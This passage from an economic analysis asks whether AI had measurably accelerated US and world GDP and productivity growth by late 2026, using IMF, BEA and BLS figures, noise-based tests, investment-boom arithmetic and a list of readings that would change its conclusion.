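If waiting would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a 10% probability is enough to justify acting. Collecting more data or preparing a payment system costs little, so a low threshold makes sense for those steps, but a large permanent tax needs stronger evidence. Payments that increase gradually with the capital share would do less damage after a false alarm than a programme that starts all at once.

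People may still notice too late even if they choose a measure nearer the cause. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven research progress at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from 15 July had crossed their early-warning threshold by that date. That judgement took almost four months to appear, longer than a first GDP estimate takes.

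Companies can also change their behaviour to stay below a threshold. Pachocki proposes shared limits on pretraining loss, which companies would agree not to pass until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Lorica describes two of the flaws. Companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover, or use the pause to find better training methods. A limit on loss would therefore need to be combined with limits on what the finished models can do.

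## A worked reading: has growth accelerated by late 2026?

A government that planned to act on AI once GDP growth accelerated would still have been waiting in late 2026. US and world output were growing about as fast as before the pandemic. US output per hour was growing faster than in the 2010s, but not by enough to rule out noise.

### Yearly growth

Most of the figures below come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, and those for 2017 come from the 2025 edition. Kurtenbach (2026), *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, gives the October figures for world growth at purchasing power parity (PPP) from 2025 onward and for US growth from 2026 onward.

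| Year | United States | World, at PPP | World, at market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.5% | 3.8% | – |
| 2018 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| 2019 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| 2020 | −2.1% | −2.7% | −3.0% |
| 2021 | 6.2% | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| 2022 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 2023 | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 2024 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| 2025 | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 2.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
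| 2027 (forecast) | 2.3% | 3.4% | 2.6% |

The start of 2022 is a convenient dividing date because it leaves five years on each side, counting the forecast for 2026, and keeps the 2020 recession and the 2021 rebound in the same window. US growth averaged 2.4% in 2017–21 and 2.5% in 2022–26, a rise of 0.1 percentage points. With yearly noise of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference (how much it would typically vary through noise alone) is about 0.9 points, so the rise would have to exceed 1.6 points to pass the test. World growth at PPP rose by 0.5 points, from 2.9% to 3.4%, which also fails the test.

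Other dates give different answers.

| Years compared | Change in US growth | Change in world growth | Standard error | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–21 and 2022–26 | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 2016–20 and 2021–25 | +1.8 | +1.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 2018–22 and 2023–26 | +0.1 | +0.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 2008–17 and 2023–26 | +0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2017–19 and 2022–26, leaving out 2020–21 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

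Only the second comparison passes, because one of its windows contains the recession and the other contains the rebound. The third, whose later window starts just after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, shows almost no acceleration. The fourth looks better for the United States, but its earlier window includes the Great Recession.

The last comparison is the most sensitive. Without 2020 and 2021, the noise in US growth is only about 0.4 points, so a rise of half a point would pass. Instead, US growth fell slightly, from 2.7% to 2.5%. World growth, which is even steadier outside the pandemic, barely changed.

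The 2026 forecast barely affects these results. If US growth this year were 3% instead of 2.3%, the five-year average would rise by only 0.14 points. A small acceleration could still have gone undetected, because a 90% confidence range for the change in US growth in the first comparison runs from about −1.5 to +1.6 points.

Growth in the typical rich country has not accelerated either. By the IMF's figures, the median advanced economy grew by 2.8% in 2018, 2.1% in 2019 and 1.7% in 2025. World growth has become more concentrated. Kurtenbach reports that 32 countries accounted for 95% of it in October, compared with 54 in April. The IMF attributes the shift to the war's effect on energy supplies and to demand for AI equipment, which help some countries and hurt others. Growth has changed a lot in individual countries, but the world average has stayed steady so far.

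### The strong third quarter

The most recent US figure looks more like an acceleration, with growth rising from an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 to 4.3% in the third. Successive estimates, most of them in BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), show why one quarter deserves little weight.

| Quarter | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
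| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | – | 4.3% |

In August, BEA's figures showed growth slowing by 0.6 percentage points between the first and second quarters. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), published a month later, revised the slowdown to 0.3 points.

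Growth was just as strong in the third quarter of 2025, at 4.4% according to BEA. It then nearly stopped in the fourth quarter, partly because government spending fell during a 43-day shutdown. US GDP grew by about 2.3% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, the same rate the IMF forecasts for the whole year.

The latest revision also depended partly on prices. According to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), BEA raised its estimate of investment mainly because it had new producer-price data for software. A lower price index raises estimated real investment even if firms spend the same amount.

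The quarter looks stronger when measured by consumer spending and private fixed investment, which together grew at an annual rate of 5.8%, up from 4.6% in the second quarter. This measure leaves out inventories, government spending and trade, which cause many of the swings in GDP. But *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites late-November forecasts that both this measure and GDP would grow at an annual rate of 2.9% in the fourth quarter.

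### The dispute over American productivity

Output per hour is a better indicator of automation, and some economists think it is already growing faster. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice its average of 1.4% a year over the past decade. He saw this as an early sign that companies were benefiting from AI, but cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a new trend.

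The official figures published soon afterwards partly agreed. *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, a summary of the government data in the trade publication Used Car News, gives two growth rates for 2025. Productivity rose by 2.8% between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, but its average for 2025 was 2.2% above its average for 2024. Both rates are correct, but the second includes some growth from 2024 and gives less weight to growth late in 2025.

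Much of the improvement came from new data on hours. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. It left its output estimates unchanged, so estimated output per hour rose.

The starting date makes an even larger difference. The three growth rates below are all for periods ending in the third quarter of 2025. The first two are from The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*, and the third is from Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*.

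| Starting date | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | 2.0% |
| First quarter of 2021 | 1.3% |
| Start of 2023 | 2.7% |

Together they imply that productivity rose by almost 6% in about the first 15 months of the pandemic, fell by about 1% over the next two years, and then rose by about 7%. Productivity was near a peak in 2021, after layoffs had removed many people in less productive jobs, so growth measured from then looks slower. Measuring from 2023, when productivity was near a low point, makes growth look faster. The end of 2019 is the fairest starting point because it comes before the disruption.

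Newer Bureau of Labor Statistics data raise productivity growth from that date through the third quarter of 2026 to 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between late 2007 and late 2019. With noise of 1.5 points, the standard error of that 0.8-point difference is about 0.7 points, and the rise would have to exceed about 1.2 points to pass the test. Noise alone would produce a rise this large roughly one time in eight. Productivity growth has probably picked up since the 2010s, but only to about its average since 1947.

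The critics offer three main explanations that don't involve AI.

The first is the business cycle, since firms may only be shedding the spare workers they kept after the pandemic.

The second is weak hiring. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, nonfarm business output rose by 2.6% and hours by 0.2%. Since late 2019, output has grown by 2.7% a year and hours by 0.4%. Productivity therefore grew slightly faster than average in the most recent year only because hours grew more slowly.

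The third is lower immigration, which reduces the number of available workers. If the missing workers would have had less productive jobs, their absence also raises average output per hour, just as layoffs in those jobs would.

Hours could be growing slowly because workers are scarce or because AI is replacing them. A shortage of workers should push wages up, but real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the year, much less than productivity. That fits weak demand for labour better than weak supply, though the weak demand could come from AI or from ordinary caution about hiring. Some of the gap between pay and productivity may reflect consumer prices rising faster than the prices of the things firms sell.

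Productivity growth also differs between sectors. Over the year, output per hour fell by 0.1% in manufacturing but rose by 5.0% at nonfinancial corporations, where it grew at an annual rate of 8.9% in the third quarter. But these corporations' profits per unit of output also rose by 18.7%, and statisticians calculate the sector's output from incomes, including profits. A few very profitable technology companies could therefore account for a large part of the increase in output per hour.

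Quarterly productivity figures are revised as much as GDP. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of growth over the year to the third quarter, which the bureau raised to 2.4% a month later. It also raised its estimate for the quarter alone from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, mostly because GDP was revised up. The bureau calls 4.9% the highest since 2020, but in March it put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%, so it must have since lowered that figure.

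Total factor productivity (TFP) gives less support for a lasting acceleration. In the San Francisco Fed's model, high growth at the end of 2025 was much less likely when estimated from TFP than from labour productivity.

### Building AI and using it

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies can build data centres and power plants for AI, which counts as output immediately, or they can use AI to produce more of everything else. Only the second, on a large scale, would lead to a singularity.

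Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, since most of the money goes on imports. Including extra spending by people whose shares have risen brings the total to about 0.6%. Spread over three years, these increases in the level of GDP add 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

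An investment boom raises growth only while investment is rising. In the example below, the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year from a level of 100. Spending on data centres, net of imports, rises for three years, levels off and then falls. The example assumes the construction uses workers who would otherwise be idle.

| Year | Spending on data centres | Other output | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
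| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 102.0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 104.0 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 106.1 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 108.2 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 110.4 | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 112.6 | 1.1% |

Growth accelerates at the start but returns to its old rate in year 4, even though spending on data centres hasn't fallen. When spending does fall, growth drops below that rate. Growth would stay higher only if firms found productive uses for the equipment, making "other output" grow faster than 2%.

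Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is a real case of growth from building AI. According to the IMF's April figures, its growth rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 5.3% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2025. This surge would have triggered a warning rule that covered every country, but the IMF expected growth to fall to 5.2% in 2026 and 3.0% in 2027. Taiwan's growth reflects how much foreign companies were spending on chips, and is little evidence of whether the chips were replacing workers.

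The boom could also end badly. *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 中国证券报, describes the IMF's warning that investment could slow sharply if AI's profits disappoint investors. Share prices would then fall and borrowing would become harder. US growth would lose the contributions from construction and extra consumer spending. An observer who had taken the boom for the start of a singularity might then conclude that AI had stopped improving.

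### Adding the missing output

National accounts miss some of what the AI industry produces, and including it could in principle change the conclusion. The table repeats the most sensitive US comparison, between 2017–19 and 2022–26, with different corrections. It adds the first two corrections to every year from 2022 to 2026, although the missing output was probably smaller at the start of that period.

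| Correction | Change in US growth | Above 0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | No |
| Unrecorded chip exports (0.3 points a year) | +0.1 | No |
| Chip exports and free AI services (about 0.5 points a year) | +0.3 | No |
| Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound (2 points in 2024 and 4 in 2025) | +1.0 | Yes |

The upper bound would change the result here, but it would still fall short of the 1.6 points needed to pass the ordinary test. It would also put US growth in 2025 at about 6%, which few people would believe.

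The chip correction matters a little more for output per hour. If unrecorded exports were worth 0.3% of GDP a year for the past three years, counting them would raise average productivity growth since late 2019 by less than 0.2 points. That average would then exceed the 2007–19 average by almost 1.0 point, close to the 1.2 points needed.

Gross domestic income (GDI) provides a partial check, because it should include the profits from those chips. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), real GDI grew at an annual rate of 2.3% in the second quarter and 4.4% in the third, each 0.1 percentage points faster than GDP. These figures show no sign of a large and growing gap. But the BEA had earlier put second-quarter GDI growth at 2.6%, so revisions could hide a gap of 0.3 points.

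BEA estimates that gross output, which counts sales between businesses as well as final sales, grew at an annual rate of 5.0% in the second quarter, more than twice as fast as GDP. Gross output includes AI that one company sells to another, even when those sales don't raise GDP. But it also includes electricity, advertising and every other input, so the gap is at most a reason to look at which inputs firms are buying.

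### What forecasters expect

The IMF doesn't expect a singularity in the next few years. Its October forecast has US growth staying at 2.3% in 2027 and growth in advanced economies falling from 2.1% to 1.9%. The April forecasts for 2031 were 1.8% for the United States and 3.1% for the world.

In October the IMF also modelled a more optimistic scenario, in which companies build more AI infrastructure than expected and productivity gains are larger and come sooner. By 2029, world GDP is 0.6% higher than in the main forecast, and Chinese GDP is 0.7% higher, according to 中国证券报. That is about 0.2 percentage points of extra world growth a year over three years. Even if the scenario came true exactly, nobody could detect so small a gain in world GDP by 2029.

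These forecasts aren't strong evidence against explosive growth. Forecasters rely mainly on past relationships between investment, employment and output, and a singularity would break many of those relationships. In 1997 similar forecasts missed a productivity boom that had already begun.

Moll and Imas's bet against 15% growth in US GDP per head by 2033 is about a much more extreme outcome. Growth per head is now around 2%, so it would have to rise by almost two percentage points a year for seven years for them to lose. That is nearly twice the acceleration in Korinek and colleagues' substantial AI scenario. Moll and Imas could therefore win even if AI more than doubled US growth. The single-year test would detect a change long before anyone won the bet.

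### Readings that would change the verdict

As of late 2026, GDP data give no evidence that growth has accelerated in the United States or the world. Output per hour gives weak evidence that American productivity growth has recovered from its slump in the 2010s. Both results are also expected in the first years of a slow singularity, such as the one in Nordhaus's simulation, so they don't rule one out. But they count against any path on which US growth should already have reached 5%.

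The following readings would justify a different conclusion.

| Measure | Late 2026 | What would change the verdict | Earliest likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP growth over four quarters, outside a recovery from recession | 2.3% | About 4.5% | April 2027, if growth averages almost 6% for two quarters |
| Growth in US output per hour since late 2019, compared with 2007–19 | 0.8 points higher | About 1.1 to 1.2 points higher | Late 2027 |
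| US GDP growth, five-year average | 2.5% | More than 4.1% in 2027–31 | Early 2032 |
| World GDP growth, five-year average | 3.4% | More than 5.0% in 2027–31 | 2032 |

How soon output per hour would pass the test depends on how fast it grows from now on. It would pass in about one year at 5% annual growth, just over two years at 3.5%, and nearly four at 3%. At the latest yearly rate of 2.4%, the test would need about 17 more years of data. Passing would show that productivity growth was higher than in the 2010s, but it would not show that growth would keep rising.

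Growth of 4.5% would be stronger evidence of an AI-driven acceleration if output and output per hour both accelerated, and if the gains extended to industries that use AI but don't build it. The best test may come when spending on data centres stops rising. If growth then stays above 3%, the use of AI would be a likely reason. If it falls below 2%, most of AI's contribution probably came from building data centres.
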